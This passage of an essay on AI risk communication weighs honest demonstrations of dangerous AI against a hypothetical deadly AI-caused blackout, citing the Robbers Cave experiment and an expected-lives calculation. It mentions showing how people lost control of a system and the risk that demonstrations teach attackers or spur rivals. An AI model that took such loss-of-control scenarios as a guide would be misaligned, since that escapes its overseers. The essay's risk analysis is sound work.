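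People who make a demonstration have to be honest about it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay cites the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954 as evidence that common problems can unite enemies. In that experiment, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate when they had to repair the camp's water supply, which the researchers themselves had blocked. A staged AI emergency might also unite governments for a while, but once they discovered the trick, they would have good reason to doubt the next warning.

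A detailed demonstration can also teach attackers what to do, and one that mainly shows how powerful a model is may encourage rivals to build their own. Designers can control what a demonstration reveals, which nobody can do with a real disaster. They can reduce both risks by withholding the technical steps and by showing how people lost control of the system as well as what it could do.

A strict consequentialist might still prefer the disaster if it were far more persuasive than a demonstration. If the blackout were sure to cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and a demonstration by only a tenth of a point, the blackout would save 72 million more lives in expectation. But researchers can repeat a demonstration, improve it and stop if it seems to be encouraging a race, all before anyone has to consider whether a blackout that kills 800 people would have been more effective.
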